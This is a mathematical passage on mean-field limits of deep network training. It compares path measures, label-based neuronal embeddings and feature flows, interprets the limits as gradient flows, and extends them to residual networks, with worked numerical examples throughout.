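$$H_2(x)=\int a_2\,\varphi(a_1\cdot x)\,\mu_t^{(1,2)}(da_1,da_2),\qquad H_3(x)=\varphi(H_2(x))\int a_3\,\mu_t^{(3)}(da_3),$$

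$$H_4(x;a_5)=\varphi(H_3(x))\int a_4\,\mu_t^{(4|5)}(da_4\,|\,a_5),\qquad \hat y(x)=\int a_5\,\varphi(H_4(x;a_5))\,\mu_t^{(5)}(da_5).$$

The derivatives of the output, rescaled as before to stay of order one, are

$$D_4(x;a_5)=a_5\,\varphi'(H_4(x;a_5)),\qquad D_3(x)=\varphi'(H_3(x))\int a_4\,D_4(x;a_5)\,\mu_t^{(4,5)}(da_4,da_5),$$

$$D_2(x)=\varphi'(H_2(x))\,D_3(x)\int a_3\,\mu_t^{(3)}(da_3).$$

The integral in $D_3$ has to run over pairs $(a_4,a_5)$ because the two are correlated. The preprint has a product of two separate averages instead, which looks like a misprint because it would drop the correlation.

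The outer weights $a_1$ and $a_5$ don't move, and the others follow

$$\frac{da_2}{dt}=-\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y-y)D_2(x)\,\varphi(a_1\cdot x)\big],\qquad \frac{da_3}{dt}=-\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y-y)D_3(x)\,\varphi(H_2(x))\big],$$

$$\frac{da_4}{dt}=-\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y-y)D_4(x;a_5)\,\varphi(H_3(x))\big].$$

This is a McKean-Vlasov problem for a whole path. A solution is a distribution over trajectories of $\Theta$ under which $\Theta$ starts from the given initial distribution, obeys these equations, and has distribution $\mu_t$ at every time $t$.

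Araújo and colleagues prove that exactly one solution exists. The velocity of $a_2$ involves $a_1$, the velocity of $a_4$ involves $a_5$, and the velocity of $a_3$ involves no other entry, so the solution splits into independent factors:

$$\mu_t=\mu_t^{(1,2)}\times\mu_t^{(3)}\times\mu_t^{(4,5)}.$$

In a deeper network, each of the layers $3,\dots,L-2$ has its own factor. The same factorization holds for entire trajectories, not just for the weights at one time. The drawback is that all neurons in a middle layer end up with the same pre-activation. A later section explains how this affects learning.

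### A sign error in the preprint

The preprint defines the loss as $\mathcal L=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|y-\hat y|^2$ and the scaled gradient of a weight $w$ as $(y-\hat y)\,N^2\,\partial\hat y/\partial w$. It then states that the average of the scaled gradient is $N^2\,\partial\mathcal L/\partial w$. But differentiating the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(y-\hat y)\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial w}\Big],$$

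so the average is $-N^2\,\partial\mathcal L/\partial w$. The update rule subtracts the scaled gradient, so the formulas as printed would raise the loss. If the output is 1, the target is 3 and the output rises with $w$, the scaled gradient is positive and the update lowers $w$, which moves the output further from 3.

The preprint's limiting equations have the same sign error. Replacing $y-\hat y$ by $\hat y-y$ throughout corrects both, and the equations above use the corrected sign. The theorems still hold because the proofs use bounds and Lipschitz constants of the velocity, which don't depend on its sign.

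### Why the conditional distribution causes trouble

The pre-activation $H_4(x;a_5)$ depends on the distribution of $a_4$ given $a_5$, because a neuron in the last hidden layer averages only over its own incoming weights, and in the limit its last-layer weight $a_5$ distinguishes it from the other neurons in its layer.

Conditioning is a discontinuous operation. The weights of networks A and B from the previous section illustrate this. Suppose that every neuron below the last hidden layer outputs 1, and compare two distributions of the pair $(a_4,a_5)$:

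| | Distribution of $(a_4,a_5)$ | Pre-activations | Output with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | half at (3, 1), half at (−1, 1) | 1 for all neurons | 1 |
| Q | half at (3, 1.01), half at (−1, 0.99) | 3 for half, −1 for half | 1.515 |

Under P, knowing that $a_5=1$ gives no information about $a_4$, so every neuron averages over incoming weights of 3 and −1. Under Q, a neuron with $a_5=1.01$ has only incoming weights of 3. Moving each point of Q by 0.01 gives P, so the two are very close in Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Yet their outputs differ by about 0.5, and this difference does not vanish as Q approaches P.

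This breaks the fixed-point proof that works for one hidden layer. That proof repeatedly computes a new guess for the evolving distribution from the previous one, and showing that the guesses converge requires nearby guesses to give nearby velocities. Araújo and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously considered this kind of discontinuity in the McKean-Vlasov literature.

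They avoid it by restricting the guesses to "special" measures. In a special measure, a fixed function $F$ gives the trajectory of the weight next to the last layer from its starting value and the last-layer weight,

$$a_4(t)=F\big(a_4(0),a_5\big)(t).$$

At any time $t$, a small change in the two arguments changes the result by at most $e^{Rt}$ times that amount, where $R$ is a constant. This bound rules out distributions like Q when the two values of $a_5$ are close enough. In Q, changing $a_5$ by 0.02 changes the mean incoming weight by 4, which is 200 times as much.

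For a special measure, nothing has to be conditioned at time $t$. The last-layer weight is still at its initial value, and the initial weights are independent, so we can draw a fresh starting value $u$ for the incoming weight and follow $F$:

$$H_4(x;a_5)=\varphi(H_3(x))\int F(u,a_5)(t)\,\mu_0^{(4)}(du).$$

This formula depends continuously on the measure. The rest of the proof has four steps. First, a limit of special measures is special. Second, the procedure maps special measures to special measures if $R$ is large enough. Third, every solution of the problem is special, so there is no second solution outside the restricted set. Fourth, applying the procedure enough times brings any two special measures closer together, so there is exactly one fixed point.

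Because the last layer is frozen, conditioning on the current value of $a_5$ is the same as conditioning on its initial value, and the argument uses this. If the last layer were also trained, one would have to show that the two values still carry the same information.

### From a typical path to a whole network

The solution describes a single path, but a network contains many overlapping paths. To compare the two, Araújo and colleagues build an ideal copy of the network. They draw the trajectory of each weight outside layers 2 and $L-1$ independently from its factor of the solution. They then draw the trajectory of each weight in layer 2 conditionally on that of the first-layer weight it connects to, and the trajectory of each weight in layer $L-1$ conditionally on that of the last-layer weight it connects to. Every path through the ideal copy then has the distribution of the solution.

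The actual network and its copy can start from the same weights, and they stay close over any fixed training time if the network is wide and the steps are small. Propagation of chaos now makes only paths without a common neuron independent, because two second-layer weights that leave the same neuron both depend on that neuron's input weights.

The boundedness assumption covers the function that combines a neuron's output with a weight, so the ordinary product $a\,\varphi(H)$ satisfies it only if the weights stay within a bounded range.

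### Labels that never change

Path measures rely on independent initial weights and don't distinguish network A from network B. To cover such cases, Nguyen and Pham describe each neuron by a label instead of its weights.

They give each layer $i$ a set $\Omega_i$ of labels with a probability distribution $P_i$ on it. The labels can be numbers, lists or anything else, and training doesn't change them. The top layer has a single neuron, so $\Omega_L=\{1\}$. The weights become functions: $w_1(t,c_1)$ is the list of input weights of the neuron with label $c_1$ at time $t$, and $w_i(t,c_{i-1},c_i)$ is the weight between the neurons with labels $c_{i-1}$ and $c_i$. For an ordinary fully connected network without offsets, the forward pass is

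$$H_1(t,x,c_1)=w_1(t,c_1)\cdot x,\qquad H_i(t,x,c_i)=\mathbb{E}_{C_{i-1}}\big[w_i(t,C_{i-1},c_i)\,\varphi(H_{i-1}(t,x,C_{i-1}))\big],$$

with $\hat y(t,x)=H_L(t,x,1)$. Here $C_{i-1}$ is a random label from $P_{i-1}$, and $\mathbb{E}_{C_{i-1}}$ averages over it. With squared error, the backward pass computes the error signals

$$\Delta_L=\hat y(t,x)-y,\qquad \Delta_{i-1}(c_{i-1})=\varphi'\big(H_{i-1}(t,x,c_{i-1})\big)\,\mathbb{E}_{C_i}\big[w_i(t,c_{i-1},C_i)\,\Delta_i(C_i)\big],$$

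and the weights follow the mean-field ODEs

$$\partial_tw_1(t,c_1)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_1(c_1)\,x\big],\qquad \partial_tw_i(t,c_{i-1},c_i)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_i(c_i)\,\varphi(H_{i-1}(t,x,c_{i-1}))\big].$$

The expectation in the last line is over examples $(x,y)$. Nguyen and Pham prove that the system has exactly one solution for given initial functions.

These are the particle ODEs with averages over labels in place of averages over neurons. If $\Omega_i = \{1,\dots,n_i\}$ and every label is equally likely, they are exactly the particle ODEs of a network with widths $n_1,\dots,n_{L-1}$. Finite and infinite networks therefore satisfy the same equations, as they did with one hidden layer.

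Networks A and B, for instance, have two labels in each hidden layer. In A, $w_2(c_1,c_2)$ is 3 if $c_2=1$ and −1 if $c_2=2$. In B, it is 3 if $c_1=c_2$ and −1 otherwise. The forward pass correctly gives the upper neurons pre-activations of 3 and −1 in A, and 1 and 1 in B.

Pham (2020), in the talk *A general framework for the mean field limit of multilayer neural networks*, points out that a single label space can represent every network of a given depth. For example, each hidden layer can use the interval $[0,1]$ as its label space, cut into $n_i$ equal pieces, with weight functions that are constant on each piece.

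### Drawing finite networks from an infinite one

To compare an infinite network with one that somebody actually trains, we have to match their initial weights. A neuronal embedding consists of the label spaces and a set of initial functions $w_1^0(c_1)$ and $w_i^0(c_{i-1},c_i)$. Putting random labels into these functions must produce initial weights with exactly the joint distribution of the network's own random initialization. The coupling procedure then has three steps:

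1. Choose a neuronal embedding and solve the mean-field ODEs once, starting from the functions $w_i^0$.
2. Draw a label $C_i(j)$ for each neuron $j$ of the finite network, and set its initial weights to $w_i^0(C_{i-1}(k),C_i(j))$.
3. Train the finite network with SGD on data independent of the labels, and compare each weight with $w_i(t,C_{i-1}(k),C_i(j))$, the value of the solution at the same two labels.

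The value in the third step serves the same purpose as the imaginary twin in the proof for one hidden layer. Nguyen and Pham take each weight's largest gap up to a fixed time and bound the root mean square of these gaps in each layer. With all layers trained, it goes to zero as the smallest hidden width grows and the step size shrinks. The proof goes through the particle ODEs, which are close to SGD when the steps are small and close to the limit when the hidden layers are wide.

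As an example of this comparison, let network A have input 1, target 1.5 and outer weights 1. The infinite network with A's labels and functions outputs 1.5, so its error is zero and its weights never move. Now draw 100 upper neurons, and suppose that 54 of them get label 1. These each output 3 and the rest output 0, so the finite network outputs $0.54\times3=1.62$. Its error is 0.12, and under the particle ODEs the weights of 3 start to fall at a rate of 0.12. The typical size of this initial error is 0.15 with 100 upper neurons and 0.015 with 10,000.

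Independent initial weights need a more elaborate embedding. Two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million connections but only 2,000 labels, and a function of two labels has to produce a million independent weights. This is possible if the labels contain enough information. Each upper neuron's label can contain a long list of $M$ independent random weights, and each lower neuron's label can contain a position in such lists. The weight between two neurons is then the entry at the lower neuron's position in the upper neuron's list.

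Two lower neurons with the same position would have identical outgoing weights, so the positions have to differ. This makes the labels slightly dependent, which the definition of a neuronal embedding allows. Nguyen and Pham require only that, in a layer of width $n$, knowing the earlier labels changes the expected value of any function bounded by 1 by at most $n^{-0.501}$. With distinct positions, the change is at most $2n/M$, so for $n=1{,}000$, lists of $M=64{,}000$ entries are long enough.

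The framework doesn't cover every initialization. For one embedding to work for networks of all widths, a random subset of neurons from a wide network must have the same distribution of initial weights as a narrow network. This excludes initial weights whose size grows with the width (covered in a later section). The convergence theorem also requires large initial weights to be about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution.

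### Why the choice of labels doesn't matter

Many embeddings describe the same initialization. For network A, we could replace the two labels with the numbers between 0 and 1 and set $w_2^0(c_1,c_2)$ to 3 when $c_2<\tfrac12$ and to −1 otherwise. The mean-field ODEs then have a different solution, since the functions are defined on a different space. But if we randomly draw, say, five neurons from each layer, the joint distribution of the trajectories of all weights between them is the same for both embeddings.

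Nguyen and Pham derive this from the convergence theorem. In a very wide network, SGD determines the distribution of the weights of, say, five neurons per layer without reference to any labels. The mean-field solution of each embedding approximates that distribution with an error that vanishes as the width grows. The distributions given by the mean-field solutions do not depend on the width, so they must be equal. The argument requires an embedding that covers arbitrarily wide networks, and the widest layer must not be exponentially wider than the narrowest.

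### Getting distributions back from the labels

With one hidden layer, the label description leads back to the continuity equation. For $L=2$, the neuron with label $c$ has input weights $w_1(t,c)$ and an output weight $w_2(t,c,1)$. Let $\rho_t$ be the distribution of this pair when $c$ is a random label $C$. The output is

$$\hat y(t,x)=\mathbb{E}_C\big[w_2(t,C,1)\,\varphi(w_1(t,C)\cdot x)\big]=\int a\,\varphi(w\cdot x)\,\rho_t(dw,da),$$

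so it depends on the labels only through $\rho_t$. The velocity of a neuron depends only on its own two weights and this output. The chain-rule calculation of Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, with a random label in place of an average over neurons, then gives the continuity equation for $\rho_t$.

In a deeper network, the distribution of the weights in layer $i$ is likewise the distribution of $w_i(t,C_{i-1},C_i)$, where $C_{i-1}$ and $C_i$ are random labels. The histogram of the layer's weights should approach this distribution as the network gets wider. But the histogram alone no longer determines how the weights will move, as A and B show, so we have to track how the function $w_i$ itself evolves.

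A random path has a random label in each layer. The path measure is the joint distribution of the path's weights, $w_1(t,C_1),\,w_2(t,C_1,C_2),\dots,w_L(t,C_{L-1},1)$. When the initial weights are independent and the outer layers stay frozen, the limit of this measure should be the solution of Araújo and colleagues.

### Neurons described by their features

A third description gives the labels a concrete meaning. *Modeling from Features* (Fang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) fixes a training set of $m$ examples and identifies each neuron with its list of pre-activations on them, $\mathbf h=(h(x_1),\dots,h(x_m))$, which it calls the neuron's features. This list has $m$ entries however wide the layers are, whereas a list of the neuron's incoming weights grows with the width.

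The state of hidden layer $i$ is a probability distribution $p_i$ over such lists, and a function $w_i(\mathbf h_{i-1},\mathbf h_i)$ gives the weight between two neurons with features $\mathbf h_{i-1}$ and $\mathbf h_i$. The two have to be consistent. A neuron that we describe by $\mathbf h_i$ must really have those pre-activations:

$$\int w_i(\mathbf h_{i-1},\mathbf h_i)\,\varphi(\mathbf h_{i-1})\,p_{i-1}(d\mathbf h_{i-1})=\mathbf h_i,$$

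with $\varphi$ applied to each entry. In the first hidden layer, the neuron's input weights serve as its description.

During training, a neuron's features change because its incoming weights change and because the features of the neurons below it change. Fang and colleagues call the resulting system of equations neural feature flow. They label each neuron by its initial features and follow its current features as a function of that label, so here too the labels stay fixed and the equations have no transport term.

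Fang and colleagues wanted to avoid the uniform middle layers that result from independent initial weights of fixed size. Standard practice prevents this with larger random weights, of order $\sqrt n$ when each sum is divided by the width $n$, but these weights have no limit as the width grows. Fang and colleagues therefore draw large weights, compute all the features, and then replace the weights into each neuron with the smallest ones, in the least-squares sense, that produce the same features.

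Suppose there is one training example, and 10,000 lower neurons all output 1 on it. Random weights of typical size 100 might give an upper neuron a pre-activation of 0.8. The smallest weights that do the same are all equal to 0.8. In general, the new weights are

$$w_i(\mathbf h_{i-1},\mathbf h_i)=\varphi(\mathbf h_{i-1})^{\top}K^{-1}\,\mathbf h_i,$$

where $K$ is the $m\times m$ matrix that averages $\varphi(\mathbf h_{i-1})\varphi(\mathbf h_{i-1})^{\top}$ over the lower neurons. The weights are now of order one, and different neurons in a layer still have different features. The weights are no longer independent of each other, since each is a function of the features at its two ends.

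Fang and colleagues prove that neural feature flow has exactly one solution, and that gradient descent on the whole training set, with all layers trained, follows it when the network is wide and the steps are small. They treat the number of training examples as a constant, which is restrictive because $K$ is invertible only if the layer has at least as many neurons as training examples. For MNIST's 60,000 images, each hidden layer other than the last would need at least 60,000 neurons.

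Nguyen and Pham observe that initial features can serve as labels in a neuronal embedding. If the data distribution has infinitely many possible inputs, a neuron's features are a function on an infinite set, and Nguyen and Pham suggest that other labels are then easier to handle.

| | Araújo and colleagues | Nguyen and Pham | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object that evolves | Distribution of a path of weights | Weights as functions of fixed labels | Weights and features as functions of initial features |
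| Initial weights | Independent, with a size that doesn't depend on the width | Any that a neuronal embedding can produce, independent or correlated | Close to a smooth function of nearly independent features |
| Layers trained | All except the first and last | All | All |
| Depth | $L\ge4$ | Any | $L\ge3$ |
| Training rule | SGD, fresh examples | SGD, fresh examples | Gradient descent on a fixed training set |
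| Result | Unique solution, and convergence of weights and loss | Unique solution, and convergence of weights and outputs | Unique solution, and convergence of weights, features and training loss |

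## In what sense the limit is a gradient flow

On average, SGD moves the weights in a direction that reduces the loss, so we should expect its deterministic limit to reduce the loss too. For one hidden layer, the continuity equation describes steepest descent of the population loss with respect to a particular distance between distributions of neurons. The mean-field ODEs of a deep network also describe steepest descent, but in a space of functions, and they lack some of the properties that make one hidden layer easier to analyse. In residual networks, where every neuron again has its own weights, the limit is once more a flow of distributions.

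### Steepest descent depends on the distance

A gradient flow decreases a function $F$ as fast as possible for its speed. In ordinary space, it follows $dz/dt=-\nabla F(z)$. Speed depends on how distance is measured, so a different notion of distance gives a different flow.

Take the gradient flow of $F(z_1,z_2)=\tfrac12(z_1+z_2-3)^2$ started at $(0,0)$. With the usual distance, both coordinates grow at the same rate and the flow ends at $(1.5,1.5)$. If movements in $z_2$ count double, so that the squared distance is $dz_1^2+4\,dz_2^2$, then $z_2$ moves only a quarter as fast as $z_1$ and the flow ends at $(2.4,0.6)$, a different minimizer of the same function.

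In general, if the squared distance is $\sum_i m_i\,dz_i^2$, the gradient flow satisfies

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=-\frac{1}{m_i}\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i},\qquad \frac{dF}{dt}=-\sum_i m_i\Big(\frac{dz_i}{dt}\Big)^2.$$

Choosing such a distance therefore means choosing a learning rate $1/m_i$ for each coordinate, and $F$ decreases at a rate equal to the squared speed, measured in that distance.

A similar statement makes sense without coordinates. The slope of $F$ is its largest possible decrease per unit of distance. Along any path, $F$ falls at most at the rate slope × speed, which is never more than $\tfrac12(\text{slope}^2+\text{speed}^2)$. A gradient flow is a path on which $F$ falls at exactly the rate $\tfrac12(\text{slope}^2+\text{speed}^2)$, which requires the speed to equal the slope. This definition comes from the theory of gradient flows in metric spaces by Ambrosio, Gigli and Savaré.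 *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets* (Barboni, Peyré and Vialard, 2024) applies it to distributions of weights.

### One hidden layer: moving a population of neurons

The distance that fits a population of neurons is the Wasserstein distance of order two,

$$W_2(\rho,\rho')=\Big(\min_\gamma\int|\theta-\theta'|^2\,\gamma(d\theta,d\theta')\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The minimum runs over all couplings $\gamma$, which are the ways of pairing the mass of $\rho$ with the mass of $\rho'$. Suppose one population has two neurons with weights 0 and 1, and another has two with weights 1 and 2. Pairing 0 with 1 and 1 with 2 gives a mean squared distance of 1, while pairing 0 with 2 and 1 with 1 gives 2. The minimum is 1, so $W_2=\sqrt{1}=1$. For two networks of equal width, $W_2$ is the root mean square distance between their neurons under the best matching, so it doesn't depend on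 how the neurons are labeled.

To find the direction of steepest descent, we need to know how the loss responds when neurons move. Let

$$V_\rho(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[(\hat y(x;\rho)-y)\,\sigma(x;\theta)\big].$$

This function, the first variation of the loss, measures how much the loss changes per unit of mass added at $\theta$. If the neurons move with some velocity field $u(\theta)$, the chain rule gives

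$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{dt}=\int\nabla V_\rho(\theta)\cdot u(\theta)\,\rho(d\theta).$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, among velocity fields $u$ with the same mean square, the loss falls fastest when $u$ is a positive constant multiple of $-\nabla V_\rho$. The velocity $v(\theta;\rho)$ in the continuity equation equals $-\nabla V_\rho(\theta)$, so the equation is the gradient flow of the population loss for $W_2$, and the loss falls at the rate $\int|v|^2\,d\rho$.

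This flow has a useful property that an ordinary list of weights lacks. The output $\int\sigma\,d\rho$ is linear in $\rho$, and squared error is a convex function of the output. If we mix two populations, taking a share $1-\lambda$ of one and $\lambda$ of the other, then

$$\mathcal L\big((1-\lambda)\rho+\lambda\rho'\big)\le(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L(\rho)+\lambda\,\mathcal L(\rho').$$

Convexity prevents ordinary gradient descent from getting stuck above the minimum, but it doesn't guarantee this here. The loss is convex under mixing, which removes mass from one place and adds it in another, while the gradient flow can only move mass continuously.

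A population of ReLU neurons shows the difference. Let the input and the target both be 1, and let every neuron have weights $a=1$ and $w=-1$. All the neurons output zero, so the loss is 0.5. A small change in $w$ or $a$ leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is also zero and the flow never moves. Replacing 10% of the neurons with neurons at $a=1$, $w=1$ would lower the loss to 0.405, but neurons can't jump there under the flow. If we slide the whole population from $w=-1$ to $w=1$, the loss stays flat until $w=0$ and then falls, so it is not convex along paths that move the neurons continuously. This is why theorems on reaching the lowest loss need extra conditions.

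### Deep networks: steepest descent over weight functions

With two or more hidden layers, we can start from the mean-field ODEs of Nguyen and Pham, in which weights are functions of fixed neuron labels. The natural distance between two sets of weight functions is the mean square difference, summed over layers:

$$\|W-W'\|^2=\mathbb E_C\big|w_1(C_1)-w_1'(C_1)\big|^2+\sum_{i=2}^{L}\mathbb E_C\big|w_i(C_{i-1},C_i)-w_i'(C_{i-1},C_i)\big|^2.$$

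Here $\mathbb E_C$ averages over independent random labels, while $\mathbb E$ without a subscript still averages over examples.

To compute the gradient for this distance, let the weights change at arbitrary rates $u_1(c_1)$ and $u_i(c_{i-1},c_i)$, and write $\dot H_i$ for the resulting rate of change of the pre-activations. A pre-activation changes because its incoming weights change and because the layer below changes:

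$$\dot H_i(c_i)=\mathbb E_{C_{i-1}}\Big[u_i(C_{i-1},c_i)\,\varphi(H_{i-1}(C_{i-1}))+w_i(C_{i-1},c_i)\,\varphi'(H_{i-1}(C_{i-1}))\,\dot H_{i-1}(C_{i-1})\Big].$$

Now multiply by the error signal $\Delta_i(c_i)$ and average over $c_i$. In the second term, the average of $w_i\Delta_i$ times $\varphi'$ is the definition of $\Delta_{i-1}$, so

$$\mathbb E_C\big[\Delta_i\dot H_i\big]=\mathbb E_C\big[u_i\,\Delta_i\,\varphi(H_{i-1})\big]+\mathbb E_C\big[\Delta_{i-1}\dot H_{i-1}\big].$$

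On a single example, the loss changes at the rate $(\hat y-y)\dot H_L=\Delta_L\dot H_L$. Applying the formula layer by layer from the top down to $\dot H_1=u_1\cdot x$, and then averaging over examples, we get

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{dt}=\mathbb E_C\big[u_1\cdot g_1\big]+\sum_{i=2}^{L}\mathbb E_C\big[u_i\,g_i\big],\qquad g_1=\mathbb E[\Delta_1x],\quad g_i=\mathbb E\big[\Delta_i\,\varphi(H_{i-1})\big].$$

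So $g_1,\dots,g_L$ is the gradient of the population loss for the mean-square distance. The mean-field ODEs set $\partial_tw_i=-g_i$ in every layer, which is steepest descent. Substituting $u_i=\partial_tw_i=-g_i$ gives the energy identity:

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{dt}=-\,\mathbb E_C\big|\partial_tw_1(t,C_1)\big|^2-\sum_{i=2}^{L}\mathbb E_C\big|\partial_tw_i(t,C_{i-1},C_i)\big|^2.$$

The loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the mean squared weight velocities, and it stops falling only when almost all weights have stopped moving.

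We can check the identity by hand on Network B from the earlier comparison of two small networks. Its output is 1 and its target is 1.5, so the error is −0.5, and all its outer weights are 1. Each last-layer and middle weight therefore has velocity $0.5\times1=0.5$. Every lower neuron has outgoing weights 3 and −1, which average to 1, so its error signal is −0.5 and its input weight also has velocity 0.5. By the identity, the loss should fall at a rate of $3\times0.25=0.75$. In a direct calculation, each of the three layers raises the output at a rate of 0.5, so the output rises at a rate of 1.5 and the loss changes at a rate of $-0.5\times1.5=-0.75$.

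Nguyen and Pham let each layer have its own learning rate schedule $\xi_i(t)$, which multiplies that layer's velocity. If all the schedules are the same positive function, the weights follow the same path at a different pace. If they are positive constants that differ between layers, the ODEs are steepest descent for a distance that weights layer $i$ by $1/\xi_i$. Their framework also permits negative schedules, under which a layer moves uphill. Random noise that survives in the limit also breaks the identity, because it can raise the loss. If a penalty on the size of the weights enters the loss as an average over each layer's weights, the ODEs are still steepest descent, but of the loss plus the penalty.

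### Where the layerwise learning rates come from

In a finite network, the averages over labels become averages over neurons, and the squared mean-square distance is

$$\frac1{n_1}\sum_{j}|dw_1(j)|^2+\sum_{i=2}^{L}\frac{1}{n_{i-1}n_i}\sum_{k,j}|dw_i(k,j)|^2.$$

By the rule for weighted distances, the gradient flow multiplies each ordinary partial derivative by the inverse of the corresponding coefficient in the distance. This inverse is $n_1$ in the first layer and $n_{i-1}n_i$ in the others, with $n_L=1$ at the top. Nguyen's learning rates are exactly these factors, so they convert ordinary gradients into gradients for the mean-square distance.

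Suppose both hidden layers have 1,000 neurons, the input is a single number, and every weight moves by 0.01. The squared Euclidean distance is 0.1 for the 1,000 weights in the first layer and 100 for the million weights between the hidden layers. For the same Euclidean distance, the middle weights can therefore move far less than the outer ones. The mean-square distance is 0.0001 for both layers.

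### Why no single distribution flows

With one hidden layer, relabelling the neurons never changes the loss. We can therefore take the smallest mean-square distance over all relabellings, which is the Wasserstein distance, and work with the distribution of the weights instead of a function of labels. In a deeper network, the layers' weight distributions don't determine the output, as we saw with networks A and B.

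Under the independent initialization of Araújo and colleagues, a distribution over paths does determine the output. But the output depends discontinuously on that distribution, because the last hidden layer's pre-activations involve a conditional distribution. With a target of 1, the path distributions P and Q from the earlier example have losses of 0 and about 0.13, however close together they are. The loss is therefore discontinuous in the Wasserstein distance and has no well-defined slope.

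Moving paths independently would also be wrong for a network, because many paths share each weight. In a network with four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, a billion paths pass through each first-layer neuron, and they all use the same input weights to that neuron. The mean-square distance between weight functions accounts for this sharing, since $w_1(c_1)$ is one value however many paths use it. Conditioning on a neuron then means holding its label fixed, which causes no discontinuity because labels never move.

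The loss also stops being convex in the distribution of neurons. Suppose an upper ReLU neuron has last-layer weight 1 and receives input from two types of lower neurons. Its pre-activation would be 3 if all the lower neurons were of the first type and −1 if all were of the second. If a share $\lambda$ are of the first type, the output is $\max(0,4\lambda-1)$. With a target of 2, the loss (half the squared error) is 2 at both $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=\tfrac14$, and 0.5 at $\lambda=1$. Convexity would require it to be at most 1.625 at $\lambda=\tfrac14$. It fails because the upper neuron applies its nonlinearity after averaging over the lower neurons, so the output for a mixture of lower populations is generally not the same mixture of their outputs.

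### Residual networks: a distribution at every depth

Residual networks, or ResNets, avoid weights shared between two layers of neurons. Each block of a ResNet adds a correction to a running list of numbers, the hidden state, and passes the result on. With $R$ blocks of $M$ neurons each, the state changes by

$$z_{l+1}(x)=z_l(x)+\frac{1}{RM}\sum_{m=1}^{M}f\big(z_l(x),\theta_{l,m}\big),\qquad l=0,\dots,R-1,\qquad z_0(x)=x.$$

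A typical choice is $f(z,\theta)=a\,\varphi(w\cdot z+b)$ with $\theta=(a,w,b)$, where $a$ and $w$ are vectors of the same length $D$ as the state. The neuron takes its input from the state through $w$ and adds its output to the state through $a$. Neurons in different blocks affect each other only through the state, so no weight belongs to two neurons. As long as $D$ stays fixed, the neurons in a block are interchangeable points in a fixed space, as in a network with one hidden layer.

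Lu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *A Mean-field Analysis of Deep ResNet and Beyond*, proposed a limit in which both the number of blocks and the number of neurons per block are infinite. The block index becomes a continuous depth $s$ from 0 to 1. (Lu and colleagues write $t$ for depth and $s$ for training time, the reverse of the notation here.) Let $\rho_t(s,\cdot)$ be the distribution of the neurons at depth $s$ after training time $t$. The forward pass is an ordinary differential equation in $s$:

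$$\frac{\partial z_t(s,x)}{\partial s}=\int f\big(z_t(s,x),\theta\big)\,\rho_t(s,d\theta),\qquad z_t(0,x)=x.$$

A fixed function $g$ turns the final state into the output $\hat y=g(z_t(1,x))$. Backpropagation becomes a second equation, which runs from $s=1$ back to $s=0$:

$$\frac{\partial p_t(s,x)}{\partial s}=-\Big[\int\partial_zf\big(z_t(s,x),\theta\big)\,\rho_t(s,d\theta)\Big]^{\top}p_t(s,x),\qquad p_t(1,x)=(\hat y-y)\,\nabla g\big(z_t(1,x)\big).$$

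The adjoint variable $p_t(s,x)$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the state at depth $s$. If a little extra mass at $\theta$ and depth $s$ adds $f(z_t,\theta)$ to the velocity of the state, the loss changes by $p_t\cdot f(z_t,\theta)$ averaged over the data. This is the first variation, and steepest descent moves each neuron down its gradient:

$$\frac{\partial\rho_t(s,\cdot)}{\partial t}=\nabla_\theta\cdot\Big(\rho_t(s,\cdot)\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E\big[p_t(s,x)\cdot f(z_t(s,x),\theta)\big]\Big).$$

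Ding, Chen and colleagues (2021) use this form in *Overparameterization of deep ResNet*. Each depth has its own continuity equation, and these equations are coupled because $z_t(s,x)$ depends on the blocks before $s$ and $p_t(s,x)$ on the blocks after it. For a single hidden layer, the dependence on $s$ drops out, and Ding and colleagues note that the flow reduces to the classical one. In the finite network, they multiply the ordinary gradient by $RM$ because the mean-square distance averages over all $RM$ neurons.

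The equations can be solved when the neurons are linear. Let the state be a single number, with $f(z,\theta)=\theta z$ and $g(z)=z$, and let the only training example have input 1 and target 2. If $m$ is the mean weight over all depths, the output is $e^m$. The product of $z_t$ and $p_t$ doesn't change with depth, so every weight at every depth has the same velocity, $(2-e^m)e^m$. When the initial weights have mean zero, the output starts at 1 and the weights initially rise at speed 1. The loss starts at 0.5 and initially falls at rate 1, the square of that speed. During training, $m$ converges to $\log 2\approx 0.69$.

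The same example shows that the loss isn't convex along mixtures. The loss is 1.74 at $m=-2$ and 0.5 at $m=0$, so the average is 1.12. An equal mixture of two such populations has $m=-1$ and a loss of 1.33, which is above that average.

### Transport that stays within a layer

Lu and colleagues' own training equation is a Wasserstein gradient flow for the joint distribution over weights and depth, so its divergence has a derivative in $s$ as well as $\theta$. A neuron can then reduce the loss by changing its weights or by drifting to a different depth, whereas ordinary training never moves neurons between blocks. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for multi-layer ResNets* (2021) calls the equation a modified version of the true gradient flow, and Barboni and colleagues say that it doesn't match how people train ResNets. The equation did lead Lu and colleagues to try switching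 the order of residual blocks during training, and they report strong results on benchmark datasets.

Barboni and colleagues identify the distance that matches ordinary training. It compares the two networks separately at each depth and then averages:

$$d(\rho,\rho')=\Big(\int_0^1W_2\big(\rho(s,\cdot),\rho'(s,\cdot)\big)^2\,ds\Big)^{1/2}.$$

This is the conditional optimal transport distance. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes it as comparing neurons only at the same depth.

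Requiring mass to stay at its depth can change the distance between two networks substantially, as an example from Barboni and colleagues shows. In one network, thin layers alternate between having all weights equal to 1 and all equal to −1. In the other, half the weights at every depth are 1 and half are −1. With 200 layers, each layer has thickness 0.005. If mass can move between depths, we can spread each layer over its neighbour, so the Wasserstein distance on weights and depth together is at most 0.005. When mass must stay at its depth, half the mass in every layer has to move between 1 and −1, so $d=\sqrt2$ however thin the layers are.

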